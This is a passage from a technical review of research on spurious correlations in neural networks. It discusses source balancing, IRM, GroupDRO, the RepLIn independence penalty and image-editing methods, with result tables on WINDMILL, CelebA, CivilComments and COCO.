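Sreekumar and Boddeti report that greater capacity helps on WINDMILL and hurts on the overlapping clusters, but they do not test an explanation. Memorisation is a plausible one. A network needs many hidden units to draw the core boundary on WINDMILL. On the overlapping clusters, the core boundary is a straight line, which the smallest network can draw, so a larger network may use its extra units to fit individual points.

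In the earlier example with 40,000 training examples and 1% interventional data, only about 17 of the 200 or so counterexamples would fall in the strip, and source balancing would draw each of them about 50 times. A large network can bend its boundary around these 17 points and still predict according to B in the rest of the strip, so it would classify the training data correctly but get new counterexamples wrong. A small network has to draw a smoother boundary. With 90% interventional data, the strip contains about 1,560 counterexamples, which are much harder to fit one by one.

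Larger networks may instead come closer to the best rule for the balanced data, which favours B. If A is 0 and 1 equally often, each cluster in which A and B agree has three times the weight of each cluster in which they disagree, so following B in part of the overlap reduces the training error. But this would hurt large networks at every interventional share, whereas the damage was greatest at low shares, so memorisation fits the results better. Comparing accuracy on training and test counterexamples within the strip would help to distinguish the two explanations.

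### Dependence without a drop in accuracy

Accuracy shows whether an intervention changed a network's answers, but not whether the network still has information about B in the features it uses to predict A. To find out, Sreekumar and Boddeti compared F_A and F_B, the learned features for predicting A and B. On interventional data these should be independent. Their score for feature dependence is the ratio over independent samples (RoIS):

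RoIS = dep(F_A, F_B) / average of dep(shuffled F_A, F_B)

Here dep is a normalised version of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a standard measure that detects non-linear as well as linear relationships. Shuffling pairs the F_A of one example with the F_B of another, which destroys any relationship between them. The average over many shuffles estimates the dependence expected by chance. A score of 1 means no more dependence than chance, and a score of 50 means fifty times the chance level. In the appendix, the denominator also includes a small constant to smooth the score. Since chance dependence shrinks as the sample grows, scores are comparable only between test sets of similar size.

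On WINDMILL, a large accuracy drop always came with strong dependence between the features, but when λ_off was low, accuracy hardly fell even though the features were strongly dependent. On the impossible tasks, stronger dependence came with a larger accuracy drop when interventional data were scarce, but with a smaller drop when the share of interventional data was higher.

In their 2025 paper, Sreekumar and Boddeti repeated the comparison on WINDMILL using networks with one to six hidden layers of 20 to 200 units and the normalised criterion without the shuffled baseline. The rank correlation between dependence and accuracy drop was 0.81, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the networks in the same order. Again, some networks had strong dependence but no drop in accuracy.

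One possible reason is that the score is symmetric, so it also rises if F_B contains information about A, which does not harm the prediction of A. Another is that F_A contains information about B that the final layer ignores or gives too little weight to change the answer, as with the slightly tilted boundary in CIRCLES.

Qiu and colleagues found evidence that networks keep such information. After training networks to learn the core function, they retrained only the last layer to predict the spurious one. The retrained layer still predicted it well if the spurious correlation had been strong, but the information faded during training if the two functions had agreed in only about 60% of examples. Retraining the last layer to predict the label on balanced data made the networks more robust, mainly by reducing the weights on units that carried the spurious feature. A network can therefore become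 more robust while its earlier layers still contain the spurious information. RoIS may be a useful warning sign, but it does not replace a test on interventional data.

### Polynomial degree as a measure of difficulty

Sreekumar and Boddeti define the complexity of a boundary roughly as the lowest degree of a polynomial that can reproduce it. When the blades of WINDMILL are straight, the boundary for A is four lines through the centre, which take a polynomial of degree 4. The boundary for B is a circle, which takes degree 2. When the blades are curved, no polynomial reproduces the boundary for A exactly, so the degree depends on how close the approximation must be.

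*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) instead counts the straight pieces in the simplest boundary that achieves the best accuracy. The two measures agree if the label alternates along a single coordinate. For example, five alternating regions need four pieces or a polynomial of degree 4. The measures differ on WINDMILL. A circle has no straight pieces, but so few points lie near it that an octagon can get B right more than 99.9% of the time. Eight straight edges separate the blades, so A and B are about equally simple by this count.

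Simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple features first, can be extreme. Shah and colleagues trained networks on 50 coordinates, each of which predicted the label perfectly. A single threshold on one coordinate was enough to predict the label, while along each of the others the label alternated across five regions. The networks used only the simple coordinate, and randomising the other 49 did not change their predictions.

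In another experiment, the simple coordinate predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each of the complex ones, now with seven regions, still always did. The networks still relied only on the simple coordinate. They reached 98% to almost 100% accuracy on the training data but only about 95% on new data, so they had apparently memorised the exceptions. The same networks reached 100% on new data when the simple coordinate was absent, so they had enough capacity to learn the complex ones. The benefit of larger networks on WINDMILL may therefore depend on having interventional examples and giving them enough weight.

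Qiu and colleagues show more directly that degree is not enough to predict difficulty. They compare two functions of d inputs, each of which is 1 or −1. The parity function is the product of all d inputs. The staircase function is the sign of

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_d

The longest product in both the parity and staircase functions has degree d. But the time a network needs to learn parity grows exponentially with d, while for the staircase it grows only polynomially. Parity has no shorter products to learn first, but those in the staircase are correlated with the label, and each one helps the network find the next.

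Degree also doesn't account for noise, whereas the theory in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) includes the spurious feature's noise-to-signal ratio. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that even "feature" has no general, rigorous definition, which is why earlier studies used artificial datasets with obvious features. The paper provides a definition for networks with one hidden layer.

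λ_off is still a reasonable way to rank WINDMILL tasks, since it changes only the boundary for A. But it can't be used to compare WINDMILL with photographs or text. Qiu and colleagues measure complexity by how long a network takes to learn a feature. This measure can be compared across datasets, but it requires training a network first.

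## Ten training methods with 1 to 50 per cent interventional data

The 2023 heat maps show trends on WINDMILL but few numbers. In their 2025 paper, Sreekumar and Boddeti returned to the dataset and reported the accuracy of ten training methods at five interventional shares, from β = 0.01 to 0.5. Each run used 40,000 training examples, 400 to 20,000 of them interventional, and each accuracy is an average over five random seeds.

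The code listing in the appendix sets λ_off to 6, the highest value in the 2023 experiments, and confirms that blades of the same kind are 90 degrees apart. If the reported runs used this setting, the boundary for A has eight edges with six turns each. A rule that treated the blades as straight would then be right slightly less than 60% of the time. Always answering 1 would do just as well, because the listing makes A equal to 1 with probability 0.6.

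All methods except RepLIn, which Sreekumar and Boddeti propose, used the same small network, with about 160 adjustable weights. It had one hidden layer of 40 units, whose outputs it combined into a single number, the feature F_A. A linear classifier then predicted A from F_A. Training lasted 5,000 epochs (passes through the data), in batches of 1,000 examples.

### Source balancing at five interventional shares

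Since half of the interventional examples look just like observational ones, interventional accuracy is the average of observational accuracy and accuracy on counterexamples. This gives a figure that the paper does not print:

counterexample accuracy = 2 · interventional accuracy − observational accuracy

A network that used only B would score 0% on counterexamples, while one that ignored B would do about as well on them as on other examples.

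| β | Interventional examples | Plain ERM, interventional accuracy | Plain ERM, counterexamples | Source balancing, interventional accuracy | Source balancing, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 76.9% | 60% | 73.7% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 12,000 | 69.9% | 42% | 71.2% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 4,000 | 62.8% | 26% | 73.6% | 52% |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 59.5% | 19% | 71.0% | 48% |
| 0.01 | 400 | 60.2% | 20% | 70.2% | 46% |

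Cutting the share of interventional training data from 50% to 1% lowered interventional accuracy by almost 17 points for plain ERM but only 3.5 for source balancing. The source-balanced network got about half of the counterexamples right at every share, and its observational accuracy stayed between 94% and 95%.

The results vary considerably between seeds, with standard deviations of 1.5 to 3.7 points for source balancing. Its true gain between β = 0.01 and β = 0.5 could be anywhere from zero to about eight points. Even eight points would be only half of what plain ERM gained.

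Resampling raised interventional accuracy by 10 to 12 points at shares of 10% or less, but made no clear difference at 30%. At β = 0.5, resampling and plain ERM have the same objective because half of the data is already interventional, but plain ERM scored 3.2 points higher. The amount and weighting of the data are the same, so the gap must have another cause, such as chance or the make-up of the batches. Under source balancing, each batch comes from a single source, so successive updates can move the weights in different directions.

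The linear model also predicts a flat curve, but its weight on the spurious feature comes from noise in the core feature. WINDMILL has no such noise, so noise cannot explain why source balancing never got above 74%.

### Why more data helped in 2023

In the 2023 experiments, Sreekumar and Boddeti found that more interventional data made source-balanced networks of every size more robust. Those runs used λ_off = 2, which is probably the most important difference. The eight edges of the blades make 16 turns in total when λ_off is 2, and 48 when it is 6. A network with one hidden layer of 40 units can bend its boundary only where the boundary crosses one of 40 straight lines. One line can allow bends in several edges, but 48 turns are still a lot to fit, and more examples of the boundary help little if the network cannot fit it.

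Many of the 2023 networks were larger than the 2025 network and could represent more complicated boundaries. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the smallest 2023 networks improved too.

Training length and the number of examples may also matter. If an epoch has 40,000 draws, source balancing at β = 0.01 repeats each interventional example about 250,000 times over the 2025 training run. The 2023 paper does not give the number of epochs. If its training sets were much smaller, 1% may have been only a few dozen interventional examples, so adding more would have helped.

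Another experiment in the 2025 paper suggests that the flat curve is specific to this dataset and network. A and B are coin tosses, and three more variables depend on them: C is "A or B", D is "A and B", and E is "C and not B". A fixed random network turns each variable into one part of the input, with a little noise. In the observational data, A is 1 exactly when D or E is 1, so a model can predict A from the parts of the input that encode D and E. Each intervention sets one of C, D or E by coin toss.

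In this experiment, source balancing did benefit from more interventional data. As β increased from 0.05 to 0.5, its accuracy on A rose from 73.6% to 79.7% under interventions on C, from 70.3% to 79.7% under interventions on D, and from 73.5% to 86.6% under interventions on E. The standard deviations are all below one point.

### IRM, Fish and GroupDRO

Several of the ten methods come from research on domain generalisation, which aims to train models on data from several sources, or domains, so that they perform well on a new one. On WINDMILL, these methods treat the observational and interventional data as two domains.

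IRMv1 is the practical form of invariant risk minimisation. As *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* explains, it softens a hard constraint, that the same classifier must be the best one in every environment, into a penalty. For a predictor f with loss Rₑ in environment e, it minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·f) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The number w rescales the output, so if the slope is zero in every environment, the current scale is the best one for all of them. The sample code in *Invariant Risk Minimization* estimates the slope separately on two halves of the data and multiplies the results, which keeps random errors from inflating the squared slope. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) notes that IRMv1 loses its robustness when the environments contain too few invariant features.

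The two-input linear model shows how weak this penalty can be. With s = 1, the robust predictor (ψ1 = 0.5, ψ2 = 0) is the only useful one with zero penalty. But at the source-balanced weights of 0.467 and 0.133, the slopes are only −0.009 and 0.009, and their squares add up to 0.00016. The sum of the two losses is 0.067 higher for the robust predictor than at those weights, so λ must exceed about 400 before the robust predictor has the lower total.

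Fish, from *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), compares the gradients of different domains, which are the directions in which each domain would change the weights. It favours updates that make these directions agree, so that a step that lowers the loss in one domain also lowers it in the other. On all six datasets in the original experiments, the gradients agreed more under Fish than under ERM by the end of training.

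GroupDRO (Sagawa et al.) minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. If the groups are the two sources, it would find the robust predictor in the linear model. The robust predictor has an error of 0.5 on both sources, and no predictor in that model has an interventional error below 0.5, so the robust predictor has the smallest possible worst-case loss at any β.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. SAGM matches gradients and also seeks solutions that hold up under small changes to the weights. DiWA and TEP each combine models from a pool of 20 per seed.

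| Method | Interventional, β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 | Observational, β = 0.5 | Observational, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ERM | 76.9 | 62.8 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 93.9 | 100.0 |
| Source balancing | 73.7 | 73.6 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| IRMv1 | 78.2 | 78.6 | 76.3 | 71.8 | 93.4 | 94.0 |
| Fish | 77.2 | 78.2 | 76.4 | 73.9 | 95.5 | 96.3 |
| GroupDRO | 80.1 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 71.9 | 82.0 | 92.3 |
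| SAGM | 76.4 | 77.0 | 79.9 | 72.8 | 94.8 | 94.0 |
| DiWA | 76.6 | 76.1 | 75.8 | 73.4 | 94.6 | 94.2 |
| TEP | 58.7 | 56.1 | 58.5 | 59.2 | 65.2 | 73.8 |
| RepLIn | 87.9 | 83.2 | 73.6 | 67.5 | 95.2 | 99.1 |
| RepLIn with resampling | 88.5 | 87.9 | 86.4 | 78.4 | 95.6 | 95.5 |

IRMv1 and Fish scored about five points higher than source balancing when 5% or 10% of the training data was interventional. At 1%, they led by two to four points, which is within the variation between seeds. At 50%, they did about as well as plain ERM. TEP did no better on interventional data than always answering 1.

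GroupDRO had the smallest relative accuracy drop of any method at β = 0.5, at 0.02, but its observational accuracy was 82%. At β = 0.01 its drop rose to 0.22, close to that of source balancing. Sagawa and colleagues suggest this is likely because a network that fits all of its training data has a low loss on every group, which leaves GroupDRO with little to correct, and 400 interventional examples are easier to fit individually than 2,000. They recommend stronger regularisation, such as a larger weight penalty or early stopping.

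The GroupDRO results may also help explain why source balancing stays below 74%. At β = 0.5, GroupDRO was right on 82% of the examples in which A and B agree and on 78% of the counterexamples, so B had little effect on its accuracy. About 80% may be the best accuracy this network can reach with the core rule alone. On source-balanced data, where A and B agree three quarters of the time, the GroupDRO network would be right 81% of the time and the source-balanced network 84%. A network that cannot follow the blades closely can therefore lower its training error by relying partly on B, however many interventional examples there are.

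### The independence penalty

RepLIn (Representation Learning from Interventional data) uses the fact that the intervention has made A and B independent, which these methods ignore. On interventional data, it penalizes dependence between the features F_A and F_B.

The idea came from the rank correlation of 0.81 between feature dependence and accuracy drop on WINDMILL. The correlation was 0.75 when dependence was measured by kernel canonical correlation, which measures only the strongest relationship between the features. Training with the penalty tests whether reducing the dependence reduces the drop, which the correlation alone does not show because the networks differed in size and training length.

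The penalty uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares two tables of similarities. For a batch of n examples, table K records how similar each pair of examples is in F_A, and table L does the same for F_B. After centring both tables so that every row and column averages zero, HSIC is the average product of matching entries:

HSIC(F_A, F_B) = (1/n²) · Σ Kᵢⱼ · Lᵢⱼ

If pairs that are similar in F_A also tend to be similar in F_B, the result is positive. If the features are independent, it is close to zero. The size of HSIC depends on the scale of the features, so RepLIn uses a normalised version:

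NHSIC(F_A, F_B) = HSIC(F_A, F_B) / √(HSIC(F_A, F_A) · HSIC(F_B, F_B))

In the simplest case, each feature is a single number and the similarity of two examples is the product of their values. NHSIC is then the squared correlation. Other similarity functions, or kernels, also detect non-linear relationships. Each full similarity table for a batch of 1,000 examples would have a million entries, so Sreekumar and Boddeti approximate the tables with a set of random cosine functions.

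The dependence loss is

L_dep = NHSIC(F_A, F_B), computed on interventional examples only

It leaves out observational examples because A and B really are dependent there. If B has several causes, the loss sums one such term for each cause.

A network could bring L_dep to zero by learning features that contain no information at all. To prevent this, a self-dependence loss rewards features that are related to their own labels:

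L_self = 1 − (NHSIC(F_A, A) + NHSIC(F_B, B)) / 4

This loss applies to all examples and uses only linear kernels. The total loss is

L_total = L_pred + λ_dep · L_dep + λ_self · L_self

where L_pred is the usual prediction loss. On WINDMILL, λ_dep stayed at zero for the first 66% of training and then rose gradually, reaching its full value at 99%.

With resampling, RepLIn had the highest interventional accuracy at every share of interventional data. On counterexamples it scored 81% at β = 0.5 and 61% at β = 0.01, compared with 53% and 46% for source balancing alone. Its interventional accuracy changed little between 20,000 and 2,000 interventional examples but fell by eight points between 2,000 and 400. The number of examples thus mattered more for RepLIn than for source balancing, perhaps because its networks were better at learning the core rule from them.

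At β = 0.01, plain ERM scored 60.2%, the penalty alone 67.5%, resampling alone 70.2% and the two together 78.4%, so the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. The penalty probably needs resampling partly because a mixed batch of 1,000 contains only about ten interventional examples, too few to estimate dependence reliably. Sreekumar and Boddeti write that RepLIn outperforms every baseline at all values of β, but this is true only with resampling. Without it, five of the other methods did better at β = 0.05 and six at β = 0.01.

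Some of RepLIn's advantage may come from its different network. Sreekumar and Boddeti found it hard to enforce independence on a single number, so RepLIn's features consist of two numbers, rescaled to lie on a circle. (Their discussion of the learned features mentions three numbers and a sphere.) They do not report results for source balancing with the same features.

The cause of the ceiling is also unclear. On source-balanced data, RepLIn with resampling would be right 92% of the time, and the source-balanced network 84%. A much better solution to the source-balancing objective therefore exists, at least for RepLIn's version of the network. Either a network with the single-number feature cannot represent that solution, or ordinary training fails to find it. Training a source-balanced network with RepLIn's features and no penalty would help show which.

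Sreekumar and Boddeti also checked the features directly at β = 0.5. With A fixed, they compared the distributions of F_A on interventional data for B = 0 and B = 1, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The average divergence was 0.48 for plain ERM, 0.44 for source balancing, 0.40 for GroupDRO, 0.37 for IRMv1 and 0.36 for Fish. For RepLIn, it was 0.17 without resampling and 0.18 with it. GroupDRO's feature therefore still varied considerably with B, although its accuracy hardly did.

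In the experiment with five variables, the penalty helped only when interventional data were plentiful. At β = 0.5 it raised accuracy on A by 10 to 16 points over source balancing alone. At β = 0.3 the gain was 2 to 3 points, and at 0.1 and below the penalty gave no consistent gain.

Sreekumar and Boddeti recommend RepLIn when one can anticipate the intervention but has very few examples of it. Unlike source balancing, RepLIn requires knowing which variable the intervention set and which variables normally cause that variable.

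### A sufficient share for the linear model

For the linear model, Sreekumar and Boddeti prove that the penalty leads to a robust predictor given enough interventional data. They require F_A and F_B to have no linear dependence on each other in the interventional data. Two main solutions satisfy this. The robust solution predicts A from X_A and B from X_B. The swapped solution predicts A from X_B and B from X_A, which also makes the features independent after an intervention. Both have zero penalty, so training selects the one with the lower prediction error on the training data.

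(Mixed solutions also exist, such as X_A + X_B for one feature and X_A − X_B for the other. The paper dismisses them as trivial, which is not quite right, but when all the constants are 1 they have a larger training error than the robust solution.)

Suppose that B = w·A in observational data, that X_A = w_A·A + U_A, and that B′ is the value of B after an intervention. Proposition 1 states that the robust solution has a strictly smaller training error than the swapped one if both of these conditions hold:

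β ≥ 1 − 1/|w|

β ≥ min( var(A) / (2·var(B′) + var(A)), var(U_A) / (w_A² · w² · var(A)) )

When all the constants are 1, the first condition is β ≥ 0 and the second is β ≥ 1/3. Most of the shares in the WINDMILL experiment would fail this test. But the conditions are sufficient and not necessary, as Sreekumar and Boddeti point out, and in this case they are far too strict. The appendix has exact formulas for the training error of each solution, summed over the predictions of A and B. With unit constants they give

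swapped solution: 1 + 2β − β²

robust solution: 1

The difference is β(2 − β), which is positive at any β above zero. At β = 1/3 it is 0.56, but at β = 0.01 it is only 0.02, small enough for chance variation in a finite sample to matter. Sreekumar and Boddeti also compared the two errors for 5,000 random choices of the constants. The swapped solution had the larger average error at every β, but the gap shrank as β approached zero.

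Proposition 1 is about the penalised model and gives no threshold for resampling alone, which leaves some spurious weight at every β.

In practice the penalty has a finite weight, so training may not reach either solution. Sreekumar and Boddeti tried 27,748 random combinations of λ_dep and λ_self on another linear task, with 100 inputs and a core feature noisier than the spurious one. With λ_self at 0.001, raising λ_dep from 0.001 to 1 reduced the interventional error only from 1.89 to 1.76. Raising λ_self alone reduced the dependence and the gap between the observational and interventional errors, but it increased the observational error.

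The best combination had an interventional error of 0.40, compared with a calculated 0.25 for a robust model. (The formula s/(1 + s) gives 0.20 for a robust model that also shrinks its estimate to allow for the noise.) The two weights therefore need careful tuning. Choosing them by interventional accuracy requires interventional examples that are not used for training, and few are available at β = 0.01.

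## Face attributes and toxic comments

WINDMILL's points come from a formula, so intervening on them is easy. Photographs and written comments already exist, so researchers can't go back and set one of their causes at random. For their 2025 tests on real images and text, Sreekumar and Boddeti therefore simulated interventions by choosing which existing examples to sample.

### Simulated interventions

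The photographs come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with labels for 40 attributes. Smiling is A and gender is B. For each observational example, Sreekumar and Boddeti first drew a value for smiling, with a 60% chance of a smile. They then drew a gender with probabilities that depended on that value, and picked a photograph that matched both. For interventional examples, they drew the gender regardless of the value for smiling. The causal arrow from smiling to gender exists only in the sampling procedure.

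The text comes from CivilComments, a collection of online comments with human ratings of toxicity and labels for identities such as "female". In the observational data, a comment is toxic exactly when it has the label "female". In the interventional data, toxicity is independent of that label. The intervention here sets toxicity, which the model has to predict, whereas in CelebA it sets the spurious feature. This difference matters little here, because both procedures only change how often each combination of the two attributes appears.

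A simulated intervention draws from P(A) · P′(B) · P(X | A, B). Joint balancing produces exactly this distribution when P′ is the original distribution of B. The pictures do not change, so everything else that correlates with gender in celebrity photographs, such as make-up or hair length, still does. Sreekumar and Boddeti acknowledge that such factors may be causally related to the predicted attributes.

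A ResNet-50 network, previously trained on everyday photographs, turned each face into a list of numbers, and the language model BERT did the same for each comment. Sreekumar and Boddeti trained only the layers that took these numbers as input. For the comments, and according to the appendix also for the faces, these were a linear layer followed by a linear classifier. Two linear layers in a row can compute nothing that a single one can't, so both models are in effect linear classifiers with fixed inputs. Sreekumar and Boddeti note that the ResNet-50 features are not ideal for facial attributes, which makes the smile harder to detect. This setup is close to the linear model with a noisy core feature.

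### Fewer interventional examples, lower accuracy

The table gives accuracy in per cent for source balancing, with and without RepLIn's independence penalty.

| Data | β | Observational, source balancing | Observational, with penalty | Interventional, source balancing | Interventional, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.5 | 91.4 | 86.0 | 81.1 | 82.0 |
| Faces | 0.4 | 91.5 | 86.4 | 80.6 | 81.9 |
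| Faces | 0.3 | 91.4 | 86.6 | 80.1 | 81.8 |
| Faces | 0.2 | 90.9 | 86.9 | 79.1 | 80.7 |
| Faces | 0.1 | 90.6 | 87.7 | 76.6 | 78.6 |
| Faces | 0.05 | 91.8 | 89.8 | 73.4 | 75.8 |
| Comments | 0.5 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 74.5 | 75.3 |
| Comments | 0.3 | 81.8 | 80.2 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| Comments | 0.1 | 79.8 | 77.7 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| Comments | 0.05 | 80.0 | 77.8 | 71.8 | 71.7 |
| Comments | 0.01 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 69.8 | 70.0 |

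The amount of interventional data clearly matters on the faces. Of the 30,000 training photographs, 15,000 were interventional at β = 0.5 and 1,500 at β = 0.05. The interventional accuracy of source balancing fell by 7.7 points over this range, with standard deviations below 0.3. It fell by two points between 15,000 and 6,000 interventional photographs and by almost six between 6,000 and 1,500. On WINDMILL, it fell by less than three points over the same range of β, which was within the variation between seeds.

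Under source balancing, this loss must come from having fewer distinct examples, and memorisation is a likely reason. ResNet-50 describes each photograph with about 2,000 numbers, which gives a linear classifier many accidental ways to tell a few hundred counterexamples apart. The small WINDMILL network had the opposite problem, too little capacity. Accuracy on the training counterexamples would help test whether memorisation explains the loss, but the paper does not report it.

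On the comment data, accuracy fell by less than five points even though the interventional share shrank fifty-fold. If a fair coin flip determined toxicity, the formula used for WINDMILL gives counterexample accuracies of 68% at β = 0.5 and 60% at β = 0.01.

The paper has no results for plain ERM on either dataset, so it is unclear how much resampling helped. But it was clearly not enough, since even with half of the data interventional, the relative accuracy drop was 0.11 on the faces and 0.08 on the comments. The linear model predicts that some drop will remain when the core feature is noisy.

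### Closing the gap from above

The penalty reduced the relative accuracy drop on the face data by four to seven percentage points at every β. At β = 0.5, the drop fell from 0.11 to 0.05.

However, the gap between observational and interventional accuracy can shrink because interventional accuracy rises or because observational accuracy falls. At β = 0.5, the gap on the faces narrowed by 6.2 points, with 5.4 from lower observational accuracy and only 0.9 from higher interventional accuracy. The penalty would therefore raise overall accuracy only if more than about 86% of future cases were interventional. At β = 0.05, the penalty raised interventional accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered observational accuracy by 2.0, so it would raise overall accuracy if at least 46% of future cases were interventional.

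On the toxic comments, the penalty did not raise interventional accuracy at β = 0.1 or 0.05. The drop from observational to interventional accuracy shrank only because observational accuracy fell by about two points. At β = 0.01, interventional accuracy rose by 0.2 points, much less than the standard deviation of 0.8.

As in the linear model, greater robustness comes with worse performance on observational data. A user who expects many interventions may still accept this, but a smaller drop in performance under intervention is not by itself a good reason to.

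For the face models, the rank correlation between feature dependence and accuracy drop was 0.86, slightly higher than on WINDMILL. Sreekumar and Boddeti also made heat maps of the image regions behind some predictions. The source-balanced model had responded to hair and hats, while RepLIn had responded to the area around the lips. But the researchers chose smiling faces that the source-balanced model had got wrong and RepLIn had got right, so the maps don't show how common this difference is.

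### Five variables

The experiment uses two coin tosses, A and B, and three variables that depend on them, C, D and E. It tests whether the penalty still works with several kinds of intervention. The results for B confirm the pattern described for A. The table shows how many points of accuracy the penalty added to source balancing.

| Predicted variable | Intervention on | β = 0.5 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
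|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | +15.7 | +2.6 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| A | D | +15.8 | +2.3 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| A | E | +10.1 | +2.8 | −1.2 | −1.9 |
| B | C | +9.1 | +0.7 | −1.5 | −1.3 |
| B | D | +6.8 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| B | E | +15.8 | +2.9 | −1.2 | −1.4 |

At β = 0.5 the penalty brought every accuracy above 95%, but at 0.1 and below it lowered accuracy in nine of twelve cases. This may be because the interventional data is split among three interventions. If the split is equal, each makes up only about 3% of the training set at β = 0.1. RepLIn needed a lot of interventional data in this experiment, although Sreekumar and Boddeti recommend it for cases with little.

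### Adding and removing objects

Outside such experiments, interventional images usually have to be made by editing. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) present SPIRE, a method that adds objects to photographs or removes them. They worked mainly with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlines of the objects in them. Their classifier recognised 86.6% of tennis rackets in pictures with a person but only 41.2% in pictures without one.

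SPIRE first looks for such patterns by covering the possibly spurious object with a grey box in photographs that contain both objects, and counting how often the prediction changes. Covering the people changed the prediction for "tennis racket" 63% of the time. A human then decides whether the pattern is spurious.

The next step is to edit the training data until the two objects are independent. Suppose there are 200 photographs, half with a racket and half with a person, and the two go together 90% of the time:

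| Photographs with | Original | Edited copies added by SPIRE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Half of the edited copies are made by covering one object in photographs that contain both. The other half are made by pasting one object from another picture into photographs that contain neither. This also keeps the edits themselves from predicting the label, because half of the grey boxes and half of the pasted objects appear in pictures with a racket. An earlier method that removes one of the objects at random would give totals of 90, 55, 55 and 110, so rackets would still be more common with people (62%) than without (33%).

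In the full COCO collection, about 3% of the photographs have a racket, so balancing all four groups would take a huge number of edits. SPIRE therefore only makes the presence of a racket independent of the presence of a person, by adding equal numbers of "racket only" and "person only" pictures. About 54% of the photographs have a person, as do 99% of those with a racket, so this takes about 25 edited copies of each kind for every 1,000 photographs. Rackets then appear in about 5.3% of the pictures, whether or not there are people in them.

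Plumb and colleagues found 29 patterns in which covering an object changed the prediction at least 40% of the time. They retrained the last layer of the network on edited data and tested it on unedited photographs. They measured average precision, a score of at most 100 for how well a model ranks pictures with the object above those without it. The score rose from 46.2 to 47.3 on balanced data but fell from 64.1 to 63.7 on the original mix. The gain was larger on UnRel, a separate collection of pictures of objects in unusual settings, where the score rose from 38.9 to 41.3.

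The gain was much larger in a task where the classifier relied on aeroplanes to tell runways from streets. No simple edit turns a runway into a street, so SPIRE removed the aeroplanes from every picture with aeroplanes and added them to all the others. The balanced score rose from 48.9 to 83.2, while the score on the original mix fell from 95.0 to 92.8.

Correlations in the training data did not reliably predict which patterns the network used. For example, toothbrushes and people were almost independent in COCO, yet SPIRE identified people as a cue for toothbrushes. In a controlled test with 13 pairs of objects, five pairs showed little or no loss of accuracy even when the correlation was strong. Rebalancing the data can correct little when a pattern does not come from a correlation.

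Plumb and colleagues also warn against relying on gaps in accuracy, because a method could close every gap by lowering the model's accuracy on the easy groups to its accuracy on the hard ones. The penalty largely did this on the faces at β = 0.5.

### Edits that leave traces

If a network can tell edited images from real ones, the edits can create a new shortcut. In the example with 200 photographs, every edited copy has either a racket or a person but never both. A network that detects the edits could therefore learn to predict a racket in unedited images with a person and in edited images without one. This rule is right on 340 of the 360 training images, or 94%, but on only half of a balanced set of unedited photographs. The rule works on the training set even though grey boxes alone do not predict the label.

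SPIRE's networks improved on unedited photographs, so they did not simply learn this rule. Retraining only the last layer may have prevented this, since a linear layer cannot combine "edited" and "person" in this way unless the earlier layers already do. The quality of the edits seems to have mattered less. In a test on one pair of objects, balanced accuracy was 70.4% with grey boxes and 70.2% with a more realistic fill.

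Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove a general result: if generated images differ from real ones, no amount of generated data can make the label independent of the pair formed by the spurious feature and the image's source (real or generated). Adding generated images does not change the real ones, so the spurious correlation among the real images remains as strong as before. The same could happen with true interventional data that come from a different camera or hospital. A network could then use the spurious feature only in images that look observational.

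Their remedy is to train on balanced generated images first and on real images afterwards, so that the network never sees both kinds together. They tested it on the same attributes as Sreekumar and Boddeti, smiling and gender in celebrity faces, with the majority group making up 90% to 99.9% of each class. Averaged over these settings, worst-group accuracy rose from 58.9% without generated images to 82.3% with them. When the generated faces had the same bias as the real ones, accuracy reached only 69.6%, so most of the gain came from the balance.

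The order of the two stages matters too. On pictures of dogs and birds with typical backgrounds, training on generated images first gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%, compared with 59.6% for the reverse order. Mixing generated and real images gave 59.5% when the generated images filled up the rare groups, and 48.9% when they formed a separate balanced set.

### Generated data in 2025 and 2026

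Modern image generators make better edits than grey boxes, but they have learned correlations of their own. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) points out that a text prompt does not specify which features should change together, so the generator follows the correlations in its training data. Even a minor edit can then change other features. For instance, a request to change the gender of a face might also change its expression, which would make the picture's label for smiling wrong.

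One way to limit such side effects is to protect the core feature. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) separated each bird in Waterbirds from its background and used a generator to replace only the background, four times per photograph. Using the new pictures as ordinary training data with GroupDRO gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.6%, below the 91.6% they list for GroupDRO on the original photographs. Accuracy rose to 92.5% when they first trained the network to give the same bird similar features in front of different backgrounds. As with RepLIn, using the knowledge of what the intervention had changed helped.

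*SAGE* (2026) generates images for rare groups without needing group labels. Among methods that don't use these labels, it had the highest worst-group accuracy on three benchmarks, by 0.8 to 7.7 points.

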